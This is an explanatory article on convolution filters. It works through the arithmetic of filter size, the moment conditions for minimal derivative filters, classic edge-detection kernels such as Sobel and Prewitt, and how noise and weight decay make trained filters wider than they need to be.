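# Minimal and learned convolution filters: size, redundancy and what can be read from kernels

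## What is a convolution filter, and what is meant by its size?

A convolution filter is a small grid of numbers that a computer slides across an image, taking one weighted sum at each position. Depending on the numbers, the result is a blurred copy of the image, a sharpened one or a map of its edges. Engineers used to choose the numbers by hand, but a convolutional neural network, which stacks many layers of filters, learns them from examples. These networks were recognising printed and written characters in the 1990s, and they spread through computer vision after one of them won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012.

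Each number in the grid is a weight, and a position together with its weight is a tap, so a 3×3 filter has nine taps. A filter for a one-dimensional signal, such as a sound recording or one row of pixels, has a single row of taps. Most of the arithmetic about filter size is easier to follow in one dimension.

### One filter at work

A worked example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a 3×3 image and a 2×2 filter:

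```
image        filter      output
0 1 2        0 1         19 25
3 4 5        2 3         37 43
6 7 8
```

The filter starts over the top left corner of the image, where it covers the pixels with values 0, 1, 3 and 4. It multiplies each pixel by the weight lying on it and adds the products: 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19. One step to the right the sum is 25, and the lower row gives 37 and 43. The filter fits at only four places, so the output is smaller than the input. Networks usually avoid this shrinkage by padding the image with a border of zeros.

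Strictly speaking, this operation is a correlation. Mathematical convolution first rotates the filter by 180 degrees, which would put 5 in the top left corner of the example's output instead of 19. Deep-learning libraries skip the rotation. PyTorch, for example, calls its convolution layer *Conv2d*, but the documentation defines the layer's output by cross-correlation. The choice doesn't affect a network's performance, because a layer that rotated its filters would learn them the other way round. It does matter when reading a printed filter. The row [−1, +1] makes the layer subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so a reader who flips the row first gets the sign of every edge wrong.

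### From one filter to a layer

A colour image has three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Deeper in a network, a layer may take hundreds of channels as input, each produced by the previous layer and also called a feature map. In an ordinary convolution, every output channel has a separate filter for each input channel. To compute an output channel, the layer slides each of these filters over the matching input channel, adds the results position by position, and then adds a learned number called the bias. All the filters for one output channel make up a kernel tensor.

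Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, illustrate this with a layer that turns two channels into three using 3×3 windows. It has three kernel tensors of two filters each, for a total of six filters and 54 weights, plus three biases if the layer uses them. Papers use these terms inconsistently, so "redundant kernels" can mean quite different things from one paper to another. Dumoulin and Visin, for example, use "kernel" for both a single slice and the whole stack.

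A non-linear step usually follows the convolution. The most common is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear step between them, two convolutions in a row would be equivalent to one convolution with a larger window. The ReLU also makes the bias important, because the bias determines which responses fall below zero and are replaced. For the same filter, a response of 0.3 stays positive with a bias of −0.2 but becomes zero with a bias of −0.4.

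The receptive field of a value in the network is the set of input pixels that can affect it. For a single 2×2 filter, that is four pixels. Adding a second 2×2 layer increases it to nine, and two 3×3 layers give a receptive field of 5×5 pixels. The size of the receptive field therefore depends on the network's depth as well as the size of its filters.

An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and mixes channels in one step. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), which describes a family of image classifiers for phones and other small devices, splits these operations into separate layers. A depthwise convolution applies a separate filter to each channel, combining neighbouring positions without mixing channels. A pointwise convolution, which has a 1×1 window, then takes weighted sums of the channels at each position. Together, the two layers form a depthwise-separable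 convolution.

This split makes filters much easier to study. An ordinary layer immediately adds each filter's output to perhaps hundreds of others, so the filter's shape describes only one term of the sum. In a depthwise layer, each filter's output stays in its own channel until the next layer. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, point out that in ConvNeXt, a more recent classifier with 7×7 depthwise filters, only the depthwise step in each block does any spatial filtering.

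### Window size, free weights and effective size

People call a filter large or small in at least three senses, and a filter can be large in one and small in another.

The window size is the number of taps that the designer allots, such as 3×3 or 7×7. Training does not change it.

The number of free weights is how many values training can set independently. It usually equals the number of taps, but a designer can reduce it by constraining the weights. For example, if a row of seven taps must be antisymmetric, each weight on the left is the negative of its mirror image on the right, so the middle weight is zero and only three weights are free. Dilation leaves gaps between the taps, which widens the filter without adding weights. A row of k taps with dilation d spans k + (k−1)(d−1) positions, so a 3×3 filter with d = 2 covers a 5×5 patch but still has nine weights. Dumoulin and Visin call that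 span of 5 the "effective size" of the kernel, which is unfortunate because the phrase is also the natural name for a quantity that depends on the values of the weights.

Effective size, in this value-dependent sense, is how far from its centre a filter's weights remain large. A 7×7 filter whose outer taps are all close to zero has a large window and a small effective size. Lindeberg and colleagues measure it by treating the absolute weights as if they were masses laid out along a ruler. For a row of taps with weight h(x) at position x, the centre of mass and the variance around it are

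M = Σ x·|h(x)| / Σ |h(x)|

V = Σ x²·|h(x)| / Σ |h(x)| − M²

The formula uses absolute values because the weights of a derivative filter add up to zero, and without them it would divide by zero. Multiplying the whole filter by a nonzero constant doesn't change M or V, so they describe the filter's shape, not its strength. In two dimensions, M is a pair of numbers and V is a 2×2 matrix. The diagonal of V contains the horizontal and vertical variances, and the off-diagonal term shows whether the filter tilts diagonally.

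Some values give a feel for the scale:

| Row of weights | M | V |
|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 (at positions 0 and 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| −1/2, 0, +1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −2, 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| seven equal weights | 0 | 4 |

The filters in the two middle rows both span three taps, but [1, −2, 1] has half the variance of the other because half of its absolute weight is at the centre. The filter in the first row is half a pixel off centre, as is any filter with two adjacent taps of equal strength.

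The measure multiplies each weight by its squared distance, so faint weights at the edge count heavily, which is a problem for trained filters. For example, if the row [−1/2, 0, +1/2] sits in the middle of a seven-tap window and each of the five empty taps is given a weight of 0.05, a tenth of the magnitude of the two main weights, the variance rises from 1 to 1.84, although the filter looks nearly the same. Lindeberg and colleagues met this problem in two of the eight filters they studied, whose background level was clearly different from zero, and devised a weighted version of the measure to correct for it.

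They consider the background level inessential, reasoning that later bias terms can compensate for it. That doesn't seem to hold in general. Adding a constant to every tap changes the output by that constant times the sum of the pixels under the window. This sum varies across an image while a bias stays fixed, so the bias can cancel the change exactly only if the local brightness is the same everywhere.

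### Counting the weights of a layer

For a layer with C input channels, C output channels and a k×k window, an ordinary convolution has k²C² weights, one filter for every pair of channels. A depthwise-separable convolution has k²C weights in its depthwise part and C² in its pointwise part, so k²C + C² in all. With 512 channels, and leaving out biases, that gives:

| Layer | 3×3 window | 7×7 window |
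|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,359,296 | 12,845,056 |
| Depthwise-separable | 266,752 | 287,232 |

The 3×3 column matches a real layer size in MobileNet. Howard and colleagues report 2.36 million weights for a standard convolution of this size and 0.27 million for the depthwise separable convolution that replaces it. Across the whole network, the replacement cut the weights from 29.3 million to 4.2 million and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.7% to 70.6%.

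Widening the window from 3×3 to 7×7 multiplies the weights of the ordinary layer by more than five. It adds only about 8% to the depthwise-separable layer, because nearly all the weights there mix channels. Howard and colleagues report that 1.06% of MobileNet's weights are in its 3×3 depthwise filters. Trimming taps from these filters can therefore remove only about a hundredth of such a network, so superfluous taps are of interest mainly for what we can learn from them about training and about how to read a filter.

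### How training sets the weights

A network starts with random weights. Gradient descent runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The convolution chapter of Dive into Deep Learning uses this method to recover the filter [1, −1] from an image and its edge map, using a window with exactly two weights. In one run of the code, ten steps from a random start give 1.04 and −0.93.

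Most training adds weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. *Weight Decay* in Dive into Deep Learning shows that each step multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then applies the usual correction. Repeatedly multiplying a weight by a factor such as 0.999 makes it small but never zero, whereas an L1 penalty, which is on the absolute weights, tends to set most of them to exactly zero.

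*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves that shrinking the weights and penalising their squares are equivalent for plain gradient descent, but the two differ for Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size to each weight. Many networks also rescale a layer's output to a standard range right after the convolution, so halving all of the layer's weights does not affect later layers. In such networks, weight decay acts mainly by changing the effective learning rate, which is how far a step moves the weights relative to their length. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) credits this observation to Van Laarhoven. Howard and colleagues found it important to put little or no weight decay on MobileNet's depthwise filters, because those filters have so few weights.

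### Two weights, and all the others

Subtracting one pixel from its neighbour approximates a derivative and takes two weights. The textbook example recovers these weights because its window holds only two. A 3×3 window has seven more weights than the subtraction needs, and a 7×7 window has 47 more. Training can leave these extra weights at any values that don't raise the error or the penalty too much, and trained filters tend to have non-zero weights throughout the window.

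*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, argues that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights" once one knows which features the weights connect. In one example, a 5×5 grid of weights links an early curve detector to a later one, and the strong positive weights trace the shape of a curve. Many of the essay's grids, however, were made by multiplying a 1×1 convolution with a larger one and ignoring the ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues also say that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights in their curve detectors.

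Even a network with a single filter can be hard to interpret. Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023), in *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, trained about the smallest possible convolutional network, with one filter, one bias, a ReLU and a final weighted sum, to measure the half-width of a rectangular pulse in a one-dimensional signal. The trained filter looked like a derivative, which is a sensible way to find the edges of a pulse. But although they knew everything about the data and the task, the role of the bias and the final weights was not at all obvious to them, and explaining it took a mathematical analysis of the whole network.

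## What is the smallest filter that takes a derivative?

The derivative of a signal is its slope at a point. An image has values only at whole pixels, so a filter has to estimate the slope from nearby pixels. The filter [−1, +1] does this with two weights. Numerical analysis has a simple test for which derivative a row of weights estimates and how large the error is.

### The moment conditions

Suppose the pixels sample a smooth function f at a spacing of h. Let w_j be the filter's weight at position j, counted in pixels from the point x where we want the derivative. The output is the sum of w_j·f(x + jh) over all the taps, and Taylor's theorem rewrites each sample in terms of f and its derivatives at x:

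f(x + jh) = f(x) + jh·f′(x) + (j²h²/2)·f″(x) + (j³h³/6)·f‴(x) + …

Multiplying each sample by its weight and adding them up gives

output = m₀·f(x) + m₁h·f′(x) + (m₂h²/2)·f″(x) + (m₃h³/6)·f‴(x) + …

where m_n = Σ jⁿ·w_j is the filter's n-th moment. The zeroth moment, m₀, is simply the sum of the weights.

For a first derivative, the f(x) term must vanish, so the weights must sum to 0. Otherwise a uniformly bright area, which has no slope, would produce an output. The first moment m₁ must be 1, so that dividing the output by h leaves f′(x) plus an error. In general, a filter for the k-th derivative needs m_k to be k! and m₀ to m_{k−1} to be 0. In wavelet theory, conditions of this kind are called sum rules. *Finite Difference Weights, Spectral Differentiation, and Superconvergence* (2011) proves that such conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Necessity follows from applying the filter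 to 1, x, x² and so on, whose derivatives are known.

### Two taps and the half pixel

The smallest filter that takes a derivative has two taps. Its weights must sum to 0, so a filter with only one tap would have a weight of 0. With −1 at position 0 and +1 at position 1, the sum is 0 and the first moment is 1. The second moment is also 1, so the error is about (h/2)·f″, where h is the pixel spacing. Halving the spacing halves the error, which is called first-order accuracy.

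That error depends on which point we assign the slope to. If we choose the point halfway between the two pixels, the taps sit at −1/2 and +1/2 and the second moment is 0. The leading error becomes (h²/24)·f‴, which is second order, so halving the pixel spacing cuts it to a quarter. Fornberg's *Generation of Finite Difference Formulas on Arbitrarily Spaced Grids* (1988) lists the same two weights as both a first-order formula at a pixel and a second-order formula at the halfway point.

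The row [−1/2, 0, +1/2] is centred on a pixel, but its two non-zero taps are two pixels apart. Its error is (h²/6)·f‴, where h is the pixel spacing, which is four times the error of the adjacent pair [−1, +1] at its own centre. For example, take the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64. At position 2 the slope of x³ is 12, and the centred filter gives (27 − 1)/2 = 13, an error of 1. The filter [−1, +1] gives 27 − 8 = 19, which is off by 7 as an estimate of the slope at 2, but by only 0.25 at its own centre, 2.5, where the slope is 18.75.

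There are two smallest derivative filters, and which is better depends on whether a half-pixel offset matters. The offset may not matter in a network, since a later layer can shift the result back. The off-centre filters that Lindeberg and colleagues analysed in ConvNeXt are also offset by about half a pixel from the middle of their windows.

### Why a k-th derivative needs k + 1 taps

Suppose a filter for the k-th derivative had only k non-zero taps, at positions z₁ to z_k, and take h = 1. The polynomial

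p(x) = (x − z₁)(x − z₂)…(x − z_k)

is zero at every tap, so the filter's output is zero. But p starts with xᵏ, so its k-th derivative is k! everywhere. The moment conditions make a filter exact on polynomials of degree k, because the Taylor series stops at the k-th term and the conditions fix every coefficient up to there. The output would have to be 0 and k! at once, so no such filter exists. The same argument rules out fewer than k taps, since we can fill up the list with positions of weight zero.

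For k = 2 this matches intuition. A straight line passes through any two points, so two pixels carry no information about how much a signal bends. Three are enough:

The moments of the filter [1, −2, 1] are m₀ = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, m₁ = −1 + 1 = 0 and m₂ = 1 + 1 = 2 = 2!, so it approximates a second derivative.

The bound is tight for every k. *Finite Difference Weights, Spectral Differentiation, and Superconvergence* writes the moment conditions for N taps as N linear equations and notes that their determinant is the product of all the differences between tap positions. This product is non-zero when the positions are distinct, so exactly one set of weights satisfies the conditions for any k + 1 distinct positions. The positions needn't be adjacent; for example, taps at 0, 1 and 3 give a second derivative with the weights 2/3, −1 and 1/3.

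The weights on adjacent pixels are binomial coefficients with alternating signs. Fornberg's tables give [−1, 3, −3, 1] for the third derivative and [1, −4, 6, −4, 1] for the fourth. *PDE-Net* (Long, Lu et al., 2017), which describes a network that learns physical equations from data, mentions that seven-tap filters can approximate a fifth derivative but three-tap filters can't; by the bound, six taps are enough. Solvers for physical equations traditionally use fixed rows like [1, −2, 1], but *PDE Solvers Should Be Local* (Cheng, Dong et al., 2025) replaces them with learned weights.

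### What extra taps buy

More taps can cancel more of the error. The row [1, −8, 0, 8, −1]/12 satisfies both conditions for a first derivative, and its second, third and fourth moments are also 0. Its leading error is −(h⁴/30)·f⁽⁵⁾, where f⁽⁵⁾ is the fifth derivative, so halving the pixel spacing divides this error by 16. On the cubes above, the filter gives exactly 12 at position 2.

This filter, too, has the fewest non-zero taps possible for its accuracy. N taps normally give a first derivative accuracy of order N − 1. Arranging them symmetrically can raise the order by one, and *Finite Difference Weights, Spectral Differentiation, and Superconvergence* proves that no arrangement of real positions can raise it further. Fourth-order accuracy therefore takes at least four non-zero taps, which is how many the five-tap row has.

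All these errors assume that f varies slowly from pixel to pixel. The frequency response, the factor by which a filter multiplies a sine wave of each frequency, also covers signals that vary quickly. Take the wave sin(ωx), with one pixel as the unit of length, so that the wavelength is 2π/ω pixels. Its true derivative is ω·cos(ωx). For the two smallest filters, a little trigonometry gives

[−1, +1]: sin(ω(x + 1)) − sin(ωx) = 2 sin(ω/2)·cos(ω(x + 1/2))

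[−1/2, 0, +1/2]: (sin(ω(x + 1)) − sin(ω(x − 1)))/2 = sin(ω)·cos(ωx)

The two-tap filter replaces the correct factor ω with 2 sin(ω/2) and shifts the result by half a pixel. The centred filter uses sin ω and causes no shift. The five-tap filter uses (8 sin ω − sin 2ω)/6.

| Wavelength | True factor | [−1, +1] | [−1/2, 0, +1/2] | [1, −8, 0, 8, −1]/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.383 | 0.392 |
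| 8 pixels | 0.785 | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.776 |
| 4 pixels | 1.571 | 1.414 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 2 pixels | 3.142 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |

At a wavelength of 8 pixels, the centred filter's estimate of the derivative is 10% too low and the five-tap filter's is about 1% too low. At 4 pixels, the two-tap filter is the most accurate of the three, if we accept its half-pixel offset. The centred and five-tap filters both output zero when pixels alternate between two values, which is the finest pattern a row can hold.

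The longer filter also has trouble at edges, because a Taylor expansion does not apply across a jump. On the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 the two-tap filter outputs a single 1, while the five-tap filter outputs −1/12, 7/12, 7/12, −1/12. The two negative values are small slopes that aren't in the signal. Extra taps chosen for Taylor accuracy therefore help only on smooth signals, and noisy signals need filters chosen differently, which are usually wider.

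### How much freedom a larger window leaves

A first derivative imposes two conditions. A row of five taps has five weights, so three directions remain in which the weights can move without breaking either condition. We can write these directions down explicitly. The second difference [1, −2, 1] has a sum of 0 and a first moment of 0 wherever it sits in the window, so adding any multiple of it leaves m₀ and m₁ alone. It fits into a five-tap window in three places, and every five-tap first derivative has the form

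[0, −1/2, 0, 1/2, 0] + a·[1, −2, 1, 0, 0] + b·[0, 1, −2, 1, 0] + c·[0, 0, 1, −2, 1]

for some numbers a, b and c. Several familiar filters are members of this family:

| a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | [0, 0, −1, 1, 0], the two-tap filter |
| 1/12 | 0 | −1/12 | [1, −8, 0, 8, −1]/12 |
| −1/5 | 0 | 1/5 | [−2, −1, 0, 1, 2]/10, the slope of the best-fitting line through five pixels |
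| 0 | 10 | 0 | [0, 9.5, −20, 10.5, 0] |

The weights in the last row of the table sum to 0 and have a first moment of 1, so they satisfy the moment conditions for a first derivative, but they look like a second derivative and mostly act like one. At a wavelength of 16 pixels, the second-derivative part of the output is about four times as strong as the first-derivative part, and the first-derivative part only becomes larger at wavelengths above about 63 pixels. The moment conditions describe what a filter does in the limit of very smooth signals, so two filters that satisfy them can do quite different things to an actual image. A claim that a learned filter "is a derivative" therefore needs support from the filter's frequency response, or at least its higher moments.

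Requiring a filter with n taps in a row to take a first derivative leaves n − 2 degrees of freedom, and requiring a k-th derivative leaves n − k − 1. Each further moment we fix removes one more, until n conditions determine the filter uniquely.

### Averaging, shifting and sharpening

Similar conditions on the weights define other simple operations. To preserve overall brightness, a filter's weights must sum to 1. A filter with a single tap of weight 1 copies the image if the tap is in the centre, and otherwise shifts the image by a whole number of pixels.

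The smallest average is [1/2, 1/2]. Fornberg lists the same row as the second-order formula for the value halfway between two pixels, so it is also the smallest filter that shifts an image by half a pixel. You can't tell from the weights alone which use is intended. An average centred on a pixel can also have just two nonzero taps, as in [1/2, 0, 1/2], but this row inverts an alternating pattern instead of smoothing it away. The three-tap row [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] removes the pattern.

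Sharpening exaggerates the bends in a signal. One simple way to sharpen a signal is to subtract its second derivative from it. Subtracting the second-derivative filter [1, −2, 1] from the identity filter [0, 1, 0] gives the sharpening filter [−1, 3, −1]. A symmetrical filter needs at least three taps to sharpen.

### Two dimensions

A two-dimensional filter has a moment for every pair of powers, m_ab = Σ iᵃjᵇ·w_ij, where i counts pixels across and j counts them down. Long, Lu and Dong (2018) write out the two-dimensional Taylor expansion in *PDE-Net 2.0*. A horizontal first derivative needs m₀₀ = 0 and m₁₀ = 1 as before, and also m₀₁ = 0, which keeps the vertical slope out of the output. Two taps side by side can still meet all three conditions. These conditions leave 6 free directions in a 3×3 window and 46 in a 7×7 window. Second-order accuracy at the central pixel adds three conditions,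 leaving 3 free directions in the 3×3 window. If we set m₁₀ to 1 and the other eight moments with a and b up to 2 to zero, the only 3×3 filter left is [−1/2, 0, +1/2] in the middle row with zeros above and below.

The filters that became standard in image processing are other members of this family, or close relatives:

```
Roberts           Prewitt      Sobel        Laplacian
 1  0    0  1     -1  0  1     -1  0  1     0  1  0
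 0 -1   -1  0     -1  0  1     -2  0  2     1 -4  1
                  -1  0  1     -1  0  1     0  1  0
```

(Prewitt and Sobel each have a second filter, a quarter turn of the one above, for the vertical slope.)

*Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (Roberts, 1963), an MIT doctoral thesis, introduced a pair of 2×2 filters. Each has two nonzero taps, the minimum for a derivative, and takes a difference along one diagonal. Both estimate the slope at the same point, the corner where the four pixels meet. A horizontal and a vertical [−1, +1] filter would estimate it at different points, one half a pixel to the right of the first pixel's centre and the other half a pixel below it.

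Irwin Sobel never published his filter himself. In an account reprinted on a Chinese science blog (彭, 2014, *作者40年后谈Sobel算子的由来和定义*), he traces it to a talk that he and Gary Feldman gave at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project in 1968. He wanted an estimate of the slope in brightness that depended less on the direction of an edge than Roberts's did. The 3×3 neighbourhood of a pixel contains four pairs of opposite pixels: left and right, top and bottom, and two diagonal pairs. For each pair, he divided the difference in brightness by the distance between the pixels and drew an arrow of that length along the pair. He then added the four arrows. The left–right pair is 2 pixels apart, so it contributes 1/2 of its difference to the horizontal slope. A diagonal pair is 2√2 pixels apart, and the horizontal part of its arrow is 1/√2 of the arrow's length, so it contributes 1/4. Multiplying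 by 4 gives the whole-number weights 2 and 1.

Sobel's note gives the filter's output as 16 times the average gradient, but this appears to be a slip. The first moment of his weights is 8, so the filter outputs 8 on a ramp that rises by 1 per pixel. *The Sobel operator*, a short teaching page from the University of Washington, also gives the normalizing factor as 1/8, and says that leaving it out makes no difference to edge detection.

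The rows of the Sobel filter are [−1, 0, 1] multiplied by 1, 2 and 1, so the filter is a product of a vertical smoothing with [1, 2, 1]/4 and a horizontal difference with [−1/2, 0, 1/2]. Prewitt's filter has the same difference but smooths with [1, 1, 1]/3. Neither is minimal, because two taps are enough to take a derivative and the other four only average over neighbouring rows.

The choice of smoothing affects how evenly the filter responds to edges in different directions. An online guide to image processing from the University of Edinburgh remarks that Prewitt's filter gives similar results to Sobel's but is less isotropic, meaning that its response varies more with direction. The moments explain why. With subscripts for derivatives across (x) and down (y), and with each filter scaled to a first moment of 1, the outputs are

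Sobel: f_x + (1/6)·f_xxx + (1/4)·f_xyy + …

Prewitt: f_x + (1/6)·f_xxx + (1/3)·f_xyy + …

If the two error coefficients were equal, the leading error would be the same in every direction. Sobel's 1/4 is closer to 1/6 than Prewitt's 1/3 is, and smoothing with [1, 4, 1]/6 would make the two coefficients equal. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Gradient Edge Detection*, Sobel's operator was by far the most widely used gradient operator until those based on the Gaussian and its derivatives became widely known.

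The Laplacian is the sum of the horizontal and vertical second derivatives, and its five-point filter is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical [1, −2, 1]. Five taps is the minimum for a filter that stays the same under a quarter turn, because it needs at least one ring of four equal weights and a central tap to bring the sum to 0. If the filter doesn't have to be symmetric, four taps are enough. Weights of 2/3 at (−1, 0), 1/3 at (2, 0), −2 at (0, 1) and 1 at (0, 2) satisfy all the moment conditions, but an engineer might still prefer the five-point filter because this one is lopsided and needs a window wider than 3×3.

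### Stacked filters

When nothing non-linear lies between two stacked filters, the single filter equivalent to them is easy to work out. If the first has weights p_i and the second has weights q_j, the final output is the sum of q_j·p_i·f(x + i + j) over all pairs of taps. Every pair with i + j = n lands on the same pixel, so the combined filter's weight at n is the sum of p_i·q_{n−i}. This is also the rule for multiplying polynomials, with the weights as coefficients:

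(−1 + z)(−1 + z) = 1 − 2z + z², so [−1, 1] twice gives [1, −2, 1]

(1/2 + z/2)(−1 + z) = −1/2 + z²/2, so [1/2, 1/2] and [−1, 1] give [−1/2, 0, 1/2]

The second line shows that the centred derivative is the two-tap derivative of a two-pixel average. When filters are stacked, their frequency responses multiply. The average has the response cos(ω/2), which is zero for the alternating pattern (ω = π), so the centred filter gives zero on that pattern even though the two-tap filter responds to it.

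Sobel's filter splits up in the same way, into a 2×2 average and a 2×2 difference (leaving out the scale factors):

```
1 1        -1 1        -1 0 1
1 1  then  -1 1   =    -2 0 2
                       -1 0 1
```

A network with two layers of 2×2 filters could therefore compute a Sobel derivative without a single 3×3 filter.

Applying a one-dimensional filter with m taps and then one with n taps is equivalent to applying a single filter with m + n − 1 taps. In one dimension, large filters can always be built from small ones this way. For example, any five-tap filter is a combination of two three-tap filters, because a polynomial of degree four with real coefficients always factors into two real quadratics. In two dimensions, most 5×5 filters can't be built from two 3×3 filters, because a 5×5 filter has 25 weights and two 3×3 filters have only 18 between them. A network can get around this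 limit by running many such pairs in parallel channels and adding the results.

The equivalence fails near the border of an image if the second layer pads its input with zeros, since the single large filter would have used values that the padding sets to zero. A ReLU between the layers breaks it everywhere. On the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 the filter [−1, 1] gives 0, 1, −1, 0, and a second pass gives 1, −2, 1. With a ReLU after the first pass, the −1 becomes 0 and the second pass gives 1, −1, 0. If the 1 in the original row is changed to −1, the result with the ReLU is 0, 1, −1. Reversing the signs of a linear filter's input reverses the signs of its output, which would have given −1, 1, 0, so no single filter of any size can replace the pair.

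## Why does training produce larger filters than the operation needs?

Two weights are enough to take a derivative, but a filter trained to take one in a larger window rarely ends up with only two nonzero weights. A wider filter can be more accurate when the pixels are noisy, and a penalty on large weights favours spreading the calculation over several taps. Gradient descent also leaves random values in taps that hardly affect the error, and stacking convolutions changes which of many equally good solutions training reaches.

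Short calculations establish how noise, weight decay and idle taps affect a single linear filter trained on squared error. The evidence for the effect of stacking filters comes from theorems about linear networks. None of these results covers a full image classifier.

### Noise in the pixels

Suppose every pixel has independent noise with variance σ². The filter multiplies the noise at position j by the weight w_j, and the variances of independent terms add, so the noise in the output has variance σ²·Σw_j². The filter [−1, +1] therefore doubles the noise variance, while [−1/2, 0, +1/2] halves it.

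To find the derivative filter that lets through the least noise, we minimise Σw_j² subject to the two moment conditions for a first derivative, Σw_j = 0 and Σj·w_j = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier for each condition, the solution has the form

w_j = α + β·j

In a window centred on 0, the positions add up to 0, so the first condition gives α = 0 and the second gives β = 1/Σj². For five taps, Σj² = 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the filter is the ramp [−2, −1, 0, 1, 2]/10. Only the middle tap is zero, and the largest weights are at the edges of the window.

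The ramp is less accurate than the centred filter on clean signals. At x = 0 the slope of x³ is 0, but the ramp gives (16 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 16)/10 = 3.4 and the centred filter gives 1.

| Filter | Noise variance, relative to one pixel | Output on x³ where the slope is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, +1] | 2 | 0.25 (at its own centre) |
| [−1/2, 0, +1/2] | 0.5 | 1 |
| [1, −8, 0, 8, −1]/12 | 0.90 | 0 |
| [−2, −1, 0, 1, 2]/10 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

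Of the two five-tap filters in the table, one uses its extra taps to cancel higher terms of the Taylor series and lets through more noise than the centred filter, while the other uses them to average out noise and has a larger Taylor error.

A ramp with n taps has a noise variance of 12/(n(n² − 1)), so doubling the width cuts the variance to roughly an eighth. With seven taps, the variance is 0.036, but the output on x³ rises to 7.

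The filter that training produces depends on the data. When a network must estimate the slope of a clean signal from noisy pixels, its expected squared error is the square of the filter's error on the clean signal plus σ²·Σw_j². At the steepest point of a sine wave with a wavelength of 16 pixels, the ramp has a lower expected error than the centred filter once the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 5% of the wave's amplitude. At a wavelength of 8 pixels, the threshold is about 37%. Wide filters are therefore more accurate for slowly varying signals with moderate noise, even though the operation is still a derivative.

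Chemists have used filters of this kind, called Savitzky–Golay filters, since the 1960s to smooth and differentiate spectra. The method fits a polynomial to the samples in the window by least squares and takes the polynomial's slope at the centre. On five taps, fitting a straight line or a parabola gives the ramp, and fitting a cubic gives [1, −8, 0, 8, −1]/12. Fitting a cubic on seven taps gives [22, −67, −58, 0, 58, 67, −22]/252, which is as exact on cubics as the five-tap cubic filter but has a noise variance of only 0.26. A larger window can therefore reduce noise without losing exactness on cubics.

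John Canny described a similar trade-off for edge detectors in 1986. A detector should respond clearly above the noise (good detection) and in the right place (good localisation), and widening the filter improves detection but worsens localisation. On the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, extended with zeros on the left and ones on the right, the two-tap filter outputs a single 1, and the ramp outputs 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2. Relative to the noise each filter lets through, the ramp's peak is higher, at 0.95 standard deviations compared with 0.71 for the two-tap filter. But the ramp's response covers four positions, and its highest values are only 0.1 above their neighbours, so noise can easily move the peak. The filter Canny derived for a step edge is also wider than two taps and closely resembles the derivative of a Gaussian, a bell-shaped smoothing filter.

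### Weight decay on correlated pixels

Weight decay can widen a filter even when the pixels are free of noise. Suppose the correct output is that of some target filter w*, and training adjusts a filter w to match it. For pixels x with mean zero, the filter's error is (w − w*)·x. The average square of this error is (w − w*)ᵀC(w − w*), where C is the covariance matrix of the pixels, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. With a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, training minimises

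(w − w*)ᵀC(w − w*) + λ·wᵀw

Setting the derivative to zero gives C(w − w*) + λw = 0, so

w = (C + λI)⁻¹C w*

where I is the identity matrix. If the pixels are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then C = I and the solution is w*/(1 + λ). Weight decay then shrinks the target filter without widening it.

Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, however. Take a window of four taps, the two-tap target w* = (0, −1, 1, 0), a correlation of 0.9 to the power of the distance between two pixels, and λ = 0.1. Multiplying out gives C w* = (−0.09, −0.1, 0.1, 0.09). The solution must be antisymmetric like the target, so we can write it as (−a, −b, b, a), which leaves two equations:

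0.371a + 0.09b = 0.09

0.09a + 0.2b = 0.1

They give a ≈ 0.14 and b ≈ 0.44, so the trained filter is about (−0.14, −0.44, 0.44, 0.14). The outer taps are now non-zero although the target doesn't use them.

The outer pixels are correlated with the inner ones, so they can partly replace them. Splitting a weight between two pixels lowers the sum of squares, since one weight of 1 contributes 1 but two weights of 1/2 contribute only 1/2 in total. The training objective is 0.2 for the target filter. The best filter that uses only the two middle taps, (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0), lowers it to 0.1, and using the outer taps as well lowers it to 0.088. Most of the reduction therefore comes from shrinking the weights, and widening the filter adds a little more. The trained filter has a first moment of 0.85, so it underestimates the slope of a steady ramp by about 15%.

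To see the effect in general, we can split the filter into components along the eigenvectors of C, which are patterns of pixel values that vary independently of one another. If a pattern has variance c in the data, weight decay multiplies the target's component along it by c/(c + λ). In a long window the patterns are close to sine waves. With the correlation above, their variance is about 19 for uniform brightness, 0.35 at a wavelength of 8 pixels and 0.05 for alternating pixels, so λ = 0.1 gives factors of 0.99, 0.78 and 0.34. Weight decay therefore blurs the target filter by removing mainly its fine detail.

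Noise in the pixels has the same effect on this calculation as weight decay. Independent noise of variance σ² adds σ²·wᵀw to the expected error, which is the weight-decay term with λ = σ². A network trained without weight decay would therefore learn the same four weights if the noise variance were a tenth of the pixel variance. The ramp filter differs only because its derivation fixed the slope at its correct value, whereas here the slope can shrink.

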